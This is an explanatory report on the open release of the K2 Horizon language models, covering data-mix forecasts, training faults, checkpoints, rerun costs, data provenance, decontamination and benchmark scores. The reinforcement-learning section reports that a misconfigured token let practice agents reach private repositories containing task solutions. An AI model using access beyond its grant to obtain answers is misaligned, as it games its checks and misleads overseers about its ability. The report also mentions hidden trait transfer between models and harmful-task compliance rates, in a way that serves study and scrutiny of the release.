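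In models of 1.5 billion parameters, the SFT-heavy mix did best, averaging 40.5 over 13 benchmarks and leading at every checkpoint the team tested. The web-heavy mix came last with 36.6. Based on these results, the SFT-heavy mix would have been the obvious choice for training the large models.

Instead, the team estimated how each mix would perform at full scale. For every mix, it trained 33 small models, from 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured their loss on several kinds of held-out text. It fitted curves to how each loss fell as models grew and trained for longer, then extended the curves to the sizes it planned to build. It converted these predicted losses into benchmark scores with a second formula, which it had fitted to earlier experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

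For a model of 31.2 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the method predicted the reverse order, with an average of 57.4 for the web-heavy mix, 56.7 for the math-heavy mix and 55.1 for the SFT-heavy mix. According to the team, worked answers help a small model quickly but soon stop adding much, whereas a larger model can keep learning from varied web text. The team chose the web-heavy mix and adjusted it slightly for the production runs.

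This is useful evidence for anyone who tunes data on small models, but the reversal is only a forecast. The target model was about 20 times larger than any the team had used to fit the curves, and its training was about 340 times longer. Nobody has trained a 32B model on the SFT-heavy mix to see if it does worse. The predicted reversal also appears at 3.6 billion parameters, little more than twice the size at which the SFT-heavy mix did best. So the length of training may matter more than the size of the model, or the method may be biased towards web text. The team gives no predictions for the 1.5B runs, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The gap between best and worst was only about two points in any case, and the team says new and more varied data helped more than tuning the mix.

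An outsider can't check the forecast from the released files, because all 380 checkpoints and 58 logged runs come from the six finished models rather than the small models used to make the forecast. A well-funded laboratory could afford to repeat the experiment, though. Under the assumptions used below for the flagship's cost, the largest small model needed no more than about 370 GPU-hours, and all 99 would take less than 40,000. The laboratory would have to find substitutes for the text that IFM doesn't redistribute.

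### The "/workspace" fault and other surprises

During mid-training, the models learned from 2.3 million records of an AI agent working on software projects. The K2 Team had varied the tasks carefully but overlooked the project folder, which was called /workspace in every record.

The model learned to look for the project in /workspace, and it kept looking there when a test put the project somewhere else. On tasks that didn't state the folder, it used twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%. From the fourth stage of mid-training, the team used versions of the records with different folders and added a step in which the agent checks which folder it is in.

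With only the finished weights, a user might notice some remaining bias toward /workspace but would have to guess at the reason. With the intermediate checkpoints, someone could run a direct test by putting the same project in two folders and comparing how models from before and after the fourth stage handle it. The result wouldn't prove that the repair alone caused any difference, because other data may also have changed between stages.

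Another problem arose during reinforcement learning. The team had put an access token in the agents' practice environments to raise a limit on requests to GitHub. By mistake, the token also gave the agents access to IFM's private repositories, where they could find the solutions to their tasks. The team doesn't say how many attempts this affected.

### Models trained on the same batches

Comparisons between models of different sizes are usually hard to interpret because the developers also changed the data. Four K2 Horizon models (3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B) avoid much of this problem because they trained on the same 22-trillion-token corpus, for the same number of steps and with the same batch size. The K2 Team also says that the 3.7B and 36B-A4B models saw identical batches at every step, and that the 7B and 32B models did too.

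When the team divided each model's loss by its own final value, all four followed nearly the same curve through training. This supports the idea that a developer can judge a large run by comparing its progress with a smaller run's, provided the settings scale together.

The comparison the team advertises most is between the 36B-A4B and the dense 32B, which shared a corpus but read it in different orders. The 36B-A4B uses mixture-of-value attention (MoVA), a new design. In ordinary attention, the model computes a "value" for each token, which is the information that later tokens can take from it, by multiplying the token's representation by one matrix. MoVA has 64 such matrices per layer. A router picks four for each token and mixes their outputs:

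$$V(x_t) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{V}(x_t)} p_i(x_t)\,\phi\!\left(x_t W_v^{(i)}\right)$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token's representation, the *W<sub>v</sub>* are the chosen matrices and the *p<sub>i</sub>* are their shares in the mix. The model applies the nonlinear function *φ* to each output before mixing, because otherwise the four matrices would add up to a single matrix for that token. The model stores only the mixed value, so the design takes no extra memory for long inputs.

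At the end of pre-training, the 36B-A4B trailed the 32B by 1.2 to 3.7 points on four benchmarks. It used about one seventh as many active parameters, and so about one seventh of the training compute. The two models' weights take up about the same amount of storage.

It is unknown how much of this is due to MoVA. The 36B-A4B also has ordinary experts in most of its layers, which are a well-known way to save computation. It has a new kind of gate on the output of its attention layers, and 48 layers to the other model's 64. The K2 Team writes that the two were trained with "identical settings", but its table gives the 36B-A4B a peak learning rate more than twice as high. To isolate MoVA's effect, someone would have to train the same model with a single value matrix per layer, and none of the six released models fits that description.

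The 3.7B and 36B-A4B are more closely matched. They were trained on the same batches at the same learning rate, their layers have the same width, and their active parameters are fairly close, at 3.8 billion and 4.7 billion. The main difference is that the 36B-A4B has about ten times as many total parameters. After mid-training, it scored 86.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the 3.7B scored 80.7. This pair shows roughly how much adding many rarely used parameters improves performance at similar compute per token, although the number of layers and the attention design also differ.

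The 7B and 32B are both dense, so they suit questions about size. A researcher could ask which documents the 32B retains but the 7B does not, since both were trained on each document at the same point. Researchers could also compare spikes across models. If one model spiked on a batch that another trained on without trouble, the batch can't be the only cause. The 7B had 509 spike episodes (counting discarded branches), the 32B had 105, the 3.7B had 226, and the 36B-A4B had 33.

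For these studies it helps to compare the models before post-training. The 7B and 3.7B went through reinforcement learning, but the 32B and 36B-A4B did not, so differences between the finished versions could come from size, training method, or both.

Outsiders can partly check the claim of identical batches without any GPUs. A batch of unusually hard text should raise the loss of both models in a pair at the same step, so small fluctuations in the logged loss should match more closely between paired models than between models from different pairs.

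### Following a model through its checkpoints

In its September model card, *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, IFM wrote that the intermediate checkpoints were meant to let people study how abilities change during training. The K2 Team did one such study itself, using a benchmark in which the flagship works in a live computer terminal.

Commands in a terminal sometimes hang. At the end of mid-training, the model got stuck in 12.9% of its attempts, interrupting or killing the program turn after turn. Reinforcement learning only reduced this to 11.6%, although the model stopped repeating the exact same commands. During the final fine-tuning, the model learned to wait, and the share fell below 1%.

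The team traced the change to the data. In the fine-tuning examples recorded with this terminal software, the agent waits in 70.1% of the turns that follow an unchanged screen. In similar records from the last stage of mid-training, it waits in none of the 446 such turns. To test this explanation, outsiders can run the checkpoints and count the loops, but they can't count the waits in the original examples because IFM hasn't published those datasets.

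Other changes have no explanation yet. At one point in mid-training, the 3.7B model's score fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The loss barely changed, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. Anyone who evaluated only the bad checkpoint would have underestimated the model.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), an outside study, shows one way researchers can use such material. It follows individual neurons through 56 checkpoints from three families of models (OLMoE, OpenMoE and Instella), feeding every checkpoint the same texts. K2 Horizon's 36B-A4B has 69 checkpoints and the flagship has 68, so either one would provide more than the study used.

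Work of this kind needs little hardware by the standards of the field. IFM gives a recipe for running the 36B-A4B on two H200s, the type of NVIDIA processor it used to train the models. Its recipe for the flagship splits the model across eight GPUs, which fit in one ordinary server.

### What a rerun would cost

The K2 Team doesn't disclose how many GPU-hours pre-training took, so an outsider has to estimate. The flagship's pre-training and mid-training took about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, as estimated earlier (6 × 23.6 billion × 17 trillion). An H200 can do at most about 989 trillion operations per second at the usual 16-bit precision, and real runs reach only part of that. At an assumed 40%, the flagship would need about 1.7 million GPU-hours, or about ten weeks on 1,024 GPUs. At 30%, it would need 2.3 million.

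Each dollar of hourly rent per H200 adds about $1.7 million to the cost of the rerun. If the rent were $3 an hour, the rerun would cost about $5 million.

The other models vary widely. The table uses the same rule and the same 40%, and assumes every checkpoint is as large as the final weights.

| Model | Operations | H200 GPU-hours | Published checkpoints | Storage for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
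| 0.9B | 3.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 21,000 | 36 | 0.08 TB |
| 3.7B | 5.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 380,000 | 68 | 0.7 TB |
| 7B | 9.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 700,000 | 70 | 1.3 TB |
| 36B-A4B | 6.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 470,000 | 69 | 5.2 TB |
| 32B | 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.2 million | 69 | 4.8 TB |
| 375B-A23B | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.7 million | 68 | 51.5 TB |

The 0.9B model is the only one a typical university group might hope to retrain in full. The flagship's checkpoints alone would take nearly five days to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the released training data adds another 21.6 TB.

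These estimates are low because the rule of thumb leaves out the computation needed to relate the tokens in a text to one another. That computation grows with the length of the text, and it would add more than a third to the flagship's total if every training sequence were one unbroken document.

The estimate also covers only a run in which nothing goes wrong. The 40 rollbacks added at most 36% to the flagship's pre-training, even if each had gone back as far as the longest one in its phase, and probably added much less. Restarts, hardware faults and the small experiments used to set the learning rate, batch size and data mix would add more, though someone who follows the published recipe can skip most of those experiments.

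Generating data is a larger expense, but the release partly spares others from it. Other models generated about 10 trillion of the pre-training tokens, and people can download much of that text instead of paying to produce it again. They would still have to regenerate data for the later stages. In post-training, the final fine-tuning adds only about 2% to the operations. The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because much of it comes from having the model attempt tasks and running the environments for them. The team logged 4.7 days of reinforcement learning for the flagship but doesn't say how many GPUs it used.

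### Three meanings of "reproduce"

In a remark published by the technology site tbreak, Eric Xing said that science depends on others being able to see the data and "reproduce the result". MBZUAI also put reproducibility in the subtitle of its announcement. Reproducibility can mean at least three things here, and K2 Horizon's release supports some of them much more than others.

The strictest form of reproduction is an identical rerun that ends with the same weights. Outsiders can't do this because they lack the multilingual text and the original mid- and post-training data. They would also need every batch in its original order, along with each restart and rollback. Even with all of this, a rerun might not match. When the K2 Team resumed its own run from the checkpoint at step 199,500, five attempts spiked, not all starting at the same step, and one got past those steps without a spike.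 Large training runs rarely repeat exactly, because the order in which thousands of processors add up their results can change the rounding.

A more realistic aim is a comparable model, trained with the same method on similar data and with similar results. The release provides much of what a team would need for this, including the training software, the settings for each stage, most of the kinds of data and a log to compare progress against. The team would have to replace the missing text and rerun the data pipelines, and differences in the result would be hard to trace. If the new model did worse on long programming tasks, for example, the cause might be the regenerated data or a mistake in the rerun. For the flagship, the team would also have to work out the phase-1 mix, since the K2 Team charts only the one for phase 2. One clue is that, according to the technical report, the two phases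 together should match the mix for the smaller models. The main obstacle is money, as tbreak also pointed out.

The release is most useful for the third aim, checking a single claim. Anyone can recount the spikes from the logs, and a group with a single eight-GPU server can score the flagship at different stages or test it for the /workspace habit. Checking some other claims, including those about the value of MoVA and the reversal in the data mix, would require new training runs. Others depend on data that IFM has described but not released.

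As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a reproduction of K2 Horizon or a study built on its checkpoints. IFM completed the November inventory only weeks earlier, so there has been little time for either.

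## Where K2 Horizon's training data came from

By the K2 Team's count, other language models generated about 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the corpus that four K2 Horizon models share. The flagship was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, of which about 7 trillion would be synthetic if the proportion was the same. The true share is probably higher, because the technical report attributes all 10 trillion to IFM's own pipelines, and IFM also used NVIDIA web datasets that contain roughly 4 trillion synthetic tokens. If more than a quarter of those were included, more than half of the shared corpus is synthetic.

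The table shows how much text the team had prepared for pre-training.

| Source | Tokens prepared | Does IFM publish the text? |
|---|---|---|
| IFM's web collection | 6.75 trillion, of which 1.9 trillion are in the top two quality tiers | Yes, but probably only part of it |
| Mathematics solutions, rewrites and dialogues | 3.3 trillion | Yes |
| Programming tasks and solutions | At least 1.9 trillion | Yes |
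| Generated texts showing planning, reasoning and similar behaviour | 3.2 trillion | Yes |
| Instructions and worked answers | 0.1 trillion | Yes |
| Public datasets from other organisations | 9.4 trillion | No, but much of it is available from the original publishers |
| Multilingual text | 1.9 trillion | No, and outsiders can get only some of it elsewhere |

These amounts show how much data the team had available. They total more than 26 trillion tokens, which is more than any of the models was trained on. The team gives each broad category's share of the training mix but not the number of tokens used from each dataset. For example, multilingual text made up about 7% of the mix, or about 1.5 trillion tokens in a 22-trillion-token run, although the team had 1.9 trillion available.

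### Web pages, papers and books

IFM started from *TxT360*, the corpus it had used for K2-V2. The corpus combines 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with 14 other sources such as court opinions and old books. For K2 Horizon, the K2 Team added two more web collections, ClueWeb and HPLT, and removed duplicates across all the sources. When several sources contained the same document, the team kept the copy from the source highest on its priority list. For example, if a Wikipedia article had been copied onto another website, the team kept the copy from Wikipedia.

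This left 7.75 billion documents. Three classifiers rated each one for quality, and the highest rating determined its tier, so a document could reach the top tier even if only one classifier rated it that highly. The team used these ratings to build its training subsets.

The team also added a few questions to the end of each top-tier page longer than 300 words, such as how often the letter "g" occurs in the text, which verbs are most frequent, or which people are mentioned most. A program computed the answers without using GPU time. The letter counts are exact, as the team says all the answers are, but the answers about verbs and people depend on labels from spaCy, a language-processing tool that sometimes gets them wrong.

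IFM publishes its web text as TxT360-v2, which takes up 5.29 TB. At about 1.3 bytes per token, the rate for the mathematics and instruction collections, TxT360-v2 would hold about 4 trillion tokens, well short of the 6.75 trillion that the team annotated. This rough estimate suggests that IFM may have collected a newspaper's articles even if they don't appear in the released files.

ClueWeb is a particular problem for anyone trying to rebuild the collection because they can't simply download it. Carnegie Mellon University supplies it to organisations that sign a licence agreement. The K2 Team doesn't make clear in its account of the web data whether TxT360-v2 includes any ClueWeb pages.

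### Datasets from NVIDIA and other organisations

NVIDIA supplied about 7.5 trillion of the 9.4 trillion tokens from public datasets. The largest part, 5.6 trillion, comes from two versions of Nemotron-CC, a dataset built from Common Crawl. About three quarters of the text the K2 Team kept from Nemotron-CC is synthetic. NVIDIA produced it by using models to rephrase web pages, translate them into English and turn them into questions and answers. A sentence from someone's website may therefore appear in K2 Horizon's training data only in a model's words, which makes it much harder to find by searching for the original wording.

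The team removed answers written by Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama models from NVIDIA's instruction datasets, probably because the licences of both put conditions on models trained with their output.

Most of the remaining 1.9 trillion tokens are source code from RefineCode. The team links to the Nemotron datasets and to Stack-Edu, a smaller collection of code, but not to RefineCode, so anyone rebuilding the corpus would have to find its largest source of human-written code themselves.

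French (753 billion tokens) and Arabic (512 billion) account for two thirds of the multilingual text. Much of the French comes from the public RedPajama dataset. For 16 languages, including French and Arabic, the team used FineWeb2 or a filtered version of it. IFM doesn't host a copy of FineWeb2, but anyone can download it for free from Hugging Face under the ODC-BY licence.

The Jais corpus, which has 902 million documents and forms the core of the Arabic text, is a bigger gap. The K2 Team names some of the public datasets in the corpus, such as OSCAR and CC100, but not the books or news sources. IFM develops Jais, so it is better placed to describe this corpus than most of the others it used. The team gives no reason for withholding it.

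### The mathematics pipeline

The mathematics collection began with about 250 million different problems from openly licensed datasets. Programs had generated more than 80% of them, for instance by putting new numbers into a template. When a dataset had both training and test portions, the K2 Team used only the training portion.

Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and GPT-OSS-120B, from OpenAI, then solved the problems, writing out their reasoning before answering. The team discarded any solution that hadn't finished within 15,500 tokens or that contained stray formatting markers. It then joined each problem with its reasoning and answer in a single document. This produced 800 billion tokens from Qwen3 and 424 billion from GPT-OSS.

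The length limit unexpectedly changed the selection of problems. Most of the longest solutions were attempts to decide whether a large number was prime or to find its prime factors, whereas the team had assumed they would belong to the hardest problems. Such questions made up 4% of the problems but accounted for 59% of the Qwen3 solutions and 70% of the GPT-OSS solutions that ran over the limit.

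Next, the team used GPT-OSS to rewrite the Qwen3 solutions, because reasoning written by models tends to sound uniform and unnatural. One set of rewrites turned the solutions into study guides that teach the method, adding another 566 billion tokens. The other set, 1.5 trillion tokens, turned them into conversations, such as a debate, an interview or two students working together.

In a separate step, one copy of GPT-OSS played a student and another played a tutor who had the answer but wasn't allowed to reveal it. The student tried a problem, and the tutor asked questions until the student got it right. The team used 3.6 million hard problems, leaving out the prime numbers this time, and kept 8.1 million conversations totaling about 38 billion tokens. In 50% to 80% of them, depending on the settings, the tutor accepted the student's first attempt. Conversations got longer when the team had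 the tutor think less, but the team didn't check whether this was because the student made more mistakes or because the tutor rejected correct answers.

The whole collection contains about 3.3 trillion tokens, or 13,000 for each original problem. About 86% of it consists of Qwen3's solutions and rewrites of them. If Qwen3 solved a problem incorrectly, K2 Horizon may have been trained on the same mistake in a solution, a study guide and a conversation.

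### Why IFM left most answers unchecked

The K2 Team didn't check the mathematics solutions against known answers or run the programs in its coding data. It treats each token in a document as a separate training example, in which the model predicts that token from the text before it. If a solution contains "2+2=5", the "5" is a bad example, but the model may still learn correct notation and useful techniques from the thousands of tokens around it. Discarding every document with a wrong result would lose those useful examples and make the data less varied.

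This argument is reasonable for occasional mistakes but weaker for those a teacher makes consistently, since a model trained on thousands of solutions with the same error may learn it as a rule. The team says K2 Horizon's strong mathematics scores suggest that the data works. The scores don't show that checking the answers would have been worse, and the account of the pre-training data doesn't compare models trained on checked and unchecked answers.

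The team did check the 44 billion tokens of instruction-following data, where programs can test whether an answer has the required number of words or avoids a forbidden word. In the final fine-tuning, the team first trained the model on all the recorded attempts, right or wrong, and then again on those marked correct.

The K2 Team doesn't give an error rate for the solutions in the mathematics collection, but the collection is public, so outsiders could measure one using problems with known answers.

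### GPT-OSS-120B as the main teacher

GPT-OSS-120B also generated most of the other synthetic pre-training text. In the collections for which the K2 Team names a model and gives a size, GPT-OSS generated or rewrote about 7.6 trillion of 8.5 trillion tokens, or nearly 90%.

The team created both the programming tasks and their solutions. Each prompt combined one of 1,304 standard algorithms and data structures with a random piece of code from RefineCode and randomly chosen requirements, such as difficulty or area of use. This produced 259 million tasks. Of these, 73% ended with "Good luck!", often followed by a rocket emoji, and the team deleted the phrase.

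The largest collection started from about 6 million questions. For each question, a search program found eight related documents in the pre-training corpus, and GPT-OSS used them to write texts of many kinds, including legal memos, lesson plans and counterfactual arguments. This produced 1.1 billion documents, including a plan for measuring whether a well-known price guide affects what people pay for used motorcycles.

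The team checked these texts for repetition by compressing large batches of them, since repeated wording makes a file easier to shrink. The final version compressed about as much as ordinary web text and code, while an earlier version made without the search step and random requirements was clearly more repetitive. The test is good at detecting stock phrases, but it can't show whether a billion differently worded documents share the same opinions or factual errors.

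Readers need the technical report to find out which model generated a particular collection. On the launch-day page for SFT-Reasoning, IFM wrote only that the subsets "may have undergone" steps such as synthetic-data generation, and it didn't name GPT-OSS. Some of the older web corpus is also model-generated. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small model from a French company, generated the question-and-answer pairs in the later version of *TxT360*.

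### Teachers in mid-training and post-training

For the later stages, the K2 Team relied more on newer Chinese models. The table lists the main datasets for which the team reports both the teacher and the amount of data. The token counts include any human-written code and documents that the teacher worked from.

| Teacher | Developer | Data | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba | Explanations added to real code changes | 14.6 million documents, 181 billion tokens |
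| | | Attempts at coding tasks | 2.3 million, 70 billion tokens |
| | | Questions and answers about long documents | 6.5 million, 211 billion tokens |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | Office tasks and attempts at them | 384,000 records, 27 billion tokens |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Attempts at office tasks | 220,000, 18 billion tokens |
| | | Records from a simulated research community | 35,000, 0.7 billion tokens |
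| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | Attempts at office tasks | 46,000, 7 billion tokens |
| | | Long coding sessions | About 7 billion tokens |

Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also produced most of the data for the final fine-tuning. GPT-OSS wrote the tasks for the 2.3 million coding attempts.

All the code in the first dataset is real. The team took pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from GitHub and asked Qwen3.5 to write what the developer might have been thinking before each change. Each finished document looks like a record of someone working through the problem, but the reasoning may not match what the developer thought.

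To create the long-document questions, the team gave Qwen3.5 only a few passages of about 512 tokens each, and it wrote a question about them and answered it. The team then replaced the passages with the entire document. K2 Horizon therefore trained on answers that appear to be based on up to 512,000 tokens, although Qwen3.5 had read only about 2,000.

For hard coding tasks, the team sometimes paired the model solving the task (the solver) with an adviser model that could see the solution and the hidden tests. When the solver was about to submit faulty work, the adviser inserted a hint into the solver's reasoning without giving away the answer. Retrying failed tasks this way raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 54% to 73%. The training record leaves out the adviser's notes and the rejected draft. Even if IFM published these records, a reader would need the pipeline code to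 know that the solver had help.

The K2 Team does not name the model that wrote the 1.84 million research conversations. These conversations contain 116 billion tokens, about a tenth of the mid- and post-training data.

### Removing benchmark questions

To remove benchmark questions from the training data, a step called decontamination, the K2 Team used a program from Ai2, an American research institute. The program looked for runs of eight tokens that matched a benchmark question, extended each match as far as possible, and scored it, giving rare phrases more weight than common ones. If the score reached 0.85, the team deleted the entire document containing the match.

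The team removed 88,625 documents from 30 datasets because they matched material in benchmark tests. Two general-knowledge tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, accounted for 85% of the matches. The team found another 8,462 affected documents in the instruction data and the Arabic corpus, but hadn't finished removing them when it compiled the figures. Contamination affected at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset.

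The team acknowledges that the search can't find paraphrased or translated questions. This is a serious limitation for a corpus made largely of rewritten text. GPT-OSS's own training data may also have included benchmark questions, and the model may have reproduced their ideas in different words. The team can't rule this out, because OpenAI hasn't published the data.

The team scanned the training data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches for only 18. Those 18 cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and short programming problems. None is an agentic test like SWE-bench Verified, on which the team reports some of its best results for small models. In SWE-bench, models have to fix real bugs from GitHub projects, and K2 Horizon was trained on millions of GitHub pull requests. In its published rules for choosing those pull requests, the team doesn't mention excluding projects used in benchmarks.

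This doesn't show that K2 Horizon saw the answers, but outsiders can investigate the possibility without the missing mid-training data. IFM has released the program that selects the pull requests, so they could run it on the projects in SWE-bench and see whether it picks the changes that solve the benchmark's problems. They can also search the released pre-training collections for benchmarks that might have leaked into them.

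### Does the record stop at the teacher?

If K2 Horizon shared an odd habit with GPT-OSS, a researcher could search the released text for it, count how often it occurs, and train a small model without the documents that contain it. But the researcher couldn't find out how GPT-OSS acquired the habit, because GPT-OSS, like the other main teachers, is an open-weight model whose developer hasn't disclosed its training data.

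A defender of the release could answer that no dataset's history is complete. Common Crawl doesn't record what a web page's author had read, or whether the author was a person. A developer can publish the text its model learned from, but not another company's data. For most of the synthetic pre-training text, IFM has done what anyone could reasonably ask by this standard.

GPT-OSS wrote or rewrote trillions of tokens of K2 Horizon's corpus, so a bias in that one model could affect the mathematics, the code and the general text at the same time. This is less of a risk with web text, because its millions of authors have different blind spots. Relying on GPT-OSS also makes some questions unanswerable. If GPT-OSS memorised part of a copyrighted book and repeated it in a lesson plan, the book's author could find the passage in IFM's data but couldn't learn whether OpenAI had trained on the book.

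Many of the K2 Team's teacher models called themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning. Their developers may have trained them on text from those systems, or the names may have come from the many chatbot conversations on the web. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash often referred to a "desired oververbosity" level that nobody had asked for. The phrase appeared in 9.2% of the examples in one batch, and the team doesn't explain where it came from. The team filters out both kinds of example, which it can identify by their recognisable words.

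A trait might also pass from teacher to student through data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which a model told to be obsessed with cats wrote only lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists sometimes became fond of cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and a small Qwen model, and other researchers found it in one of Google's Gemma models. If this happened in K2 Horizon, reading the training data wouldn't reveal it.

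There are good reasons to doubt that it did. Cloud and colleagues didn't see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models, and IFM trained K2 Horizon from scratch. The title of the 2026 paper also attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, whereas K2 Horizon's pre-training adjusted all of its weights. The more likely danger is that K2 Horizon imitated errors and opinions that are visible in the text, and people can look for those in the public data.

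The defence of the release is much weaker for mid- and post-training, where IFM offers pipelines instead of the text, and rerunning them would produce different text. Outsiders can download the teachers' weights, so their developers can't block a rerun by shutting down a service. But a rerun would require the hardware to run models with hundreds of billions of parameters on millions of tasks, many in separate software environments. The team also made about 5 million requests to Keenable, a commercial search service, to find source material, and its browsing tasks used live websites.

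A researcher could still rerun a pipeline to look for a consistent bias in a teacher model's output. But some of the material can't be regenerated. The K2 Team got some of its reinforcement-learning tasks from outside vendors, and it converted 52,640 sessions from an internal coding-agent dataset into training conversations.

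## How K2 Horizon performs and how it was tested for safety

The flagship, K2-Horizon-375B-A23B, is strongest at agentic work and weakest at expert science. When the K2 Team compared it with four other open-weight models on 18 measures, it came first on two and second on eight, though the ranking depends on which models the team chose. In the team's safety tests, the flagship gave usable help on about 42% of the harmful tasks when working as an agent with tools.

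### Benchmark scores

The table compares the flagship with the best of four open-weight rivals (GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra) and the best of three closed models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5). Scores are percentages, except for GDPval-AA, which uses Elo ratings based on head-to-head comparisons.

| Benchmark | What it tests | K2 Horizon | Best open-weight rival | Best closed model |
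|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified | Multi-step work with software tools | 65.3 | 59.9 (GLM-5.2) | 71.6 (Sonnet 5) |
| GDPval-AA | Professional tasks | 1,441 | 1,498 (GLM-5.2) | 1,584 (Sonnet 5) |
| τ³-Banking | Serving bank customers with tools | 34.0 | 34.6 (GLM-5.2) | 37.3 (Sonnet 5) |
| AutomationBench | Automating office workflows | 25.3 | 26.2 (GLM-5.2) | 34.7 (Sonnet 5) |
| Apex-Agents | Long professional assignments | 24.8 | 26.9 (GLM-5.2) | 31.7 (Sonnet 5) |
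| MCPMark | Tools connected through MCP, a common standard | 67.7 | 72.4 (GLM-5.2) | 74.0 (Terra) |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 72.8 | 83.5 (MiniMax M3) | 84.7 (Sonnet 5) |
| WildClawBench | Open-ended everyday tasks | 50.9 | 56.4 (MiniMax M3) | 60.0 (Terra) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Working in a computer terminal | 70.2 | 77.9 (GLM-5.2) | 80.9 (Luna) |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | Questions about a large codebase | 48.4 | 46.4 (GLM-5.2) | No score |
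| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing problems in software projects | 42.6 | 46.7 (GLM-5.2) | 48.8 (Luna) |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 42.7 | 50.5 (GLM-5.2) | 53.6 (Sonnet 5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert questions in many fields | 32.0 | 41.1 (GLM-5.2) | 41.3 (Sonnet 5) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 87.3 | 92.9 (MiniMax M3) | 91.1 (Luna, Sonnet 5) |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 8.6 | 20.9 (GLM-5.2) | 22.9 (Terra) |
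| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 76.0 | 80.3 (MiniMax M3) | 78.3 (Luna) |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Recalling facts | 23.0 | 41.6 (Inkling) | 45.5 (Terra) |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Admitting ignorance instead of guessing | 74.7 | 81.6 (MiniMax M3) | 60.6 (Sonnet 5) |

IFM tested its own models, all at high reasoning effort, and took rivals' scores from Artificial Analysis where it could. For BrowseComp, the rivals' scores instead come from whatever setup each developer used. K2 Horizon cleared its working context whenever the context reached 95,000 tokens, so part of its ten-point deficit could come from the difference in setup.

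Small gaps mean little on some of these tests. WildClawBench has only 29 tasks, so each is worth about 3.4 points, and the K2 Team ran Apex-Agents and MCPMark only once each. The flagship's lead over GLM-5.2 on Toolathlon-Verified is more reliable. The team averaged three runs of 108 tasks, with up to 100 steps per task, and the flagship finished about six more tasks.

The flagship's Terminal-Bench score partly reflects its training with the test software. The model passed 37.8% of attempts at the end of mid-training and 46.1% after the team merged its reinforcement-learning experts. It reached 70.2% only after fine-tuning on examples recorded with Terminus 2, the program that connects the model to the terminal in this benchmark. Terminus 2 rejected 3.26 badly formatted replies per attempt from the merged model and 0.11 from the final one. Learning the format helps anyone who runs the model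 in Terminus 2, but some of the gain may not carry over to other software.

The smaller models do well for their size, especially on SWE-bench Verified. The 7B scored 72.4 and the 3.7B scored 65.6, while the best rivals in their groups scored 50.8 and 41.2. These scores most need a contamination check, because the team didn't remove matches with this benchmark from its training data. MBZUAI called the 7B the best model under 10 billion parameters. That holds on most of the team's tests, but Qwen3.5-9B beat it on GPQA Diamond by 80.6 to 75.6. The 0.9B scored 27.3 on the same test, barely better than the 25 it would get by guessing among four options.

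The K2 Team also built its own benchmark, MathErrataBench, from 200 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected them. A model reads the original version of each paper and lists the errors. K2 Horizon found 35.7% of 717 known issues without training for the task. That put it within about a percentage point of MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL, an open-weight model with 1.02 trillion parameters, but far behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which found 77.4%.

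### The index score and the missing rivals

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into a single Intelligence Index. The flagship scored 47 on launch day, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to the post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced. That score would have led the open-weight models in June, when DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 were tied for first with 44 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

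By September, Kimi K3 had scored 57, the best result for an open model at the time, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 the day before K2 Horizon came out, and two Claude models scored higher. K2 Horizon therefore trailed the best open-weight model by about ten points and the best closed ones by at least 15.

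Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests. Version 5.0.1 of the index, described on its K2-V2 page, includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 and other new evaluations. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* now gives K2 Horizon a score of 31. The score fell from 47 because of the new tests, and it is still well above the median of 18 for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. But some cheaper models from the big companies score higher. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 36 for Meta's Muse Ember, level with Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model.

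The most awkward comparison for K2 Horizon's flagship is with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which beats it on six of the nine measures the K2 Team reports for both, including Terminal-Bench (79.8 to 70.2) and τ³-Banking (48.0 to 34.0). Qwen has less than a tenth of the flagship's total parameters, though slightly more active ones. The K2 Team compared Qwen with K2 Horizon's 32B model but left it out of the flagship's table. In August the programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted that Qwen had scored 52 on the earlier index and called it "truly astonishing" (Willison, 2026).

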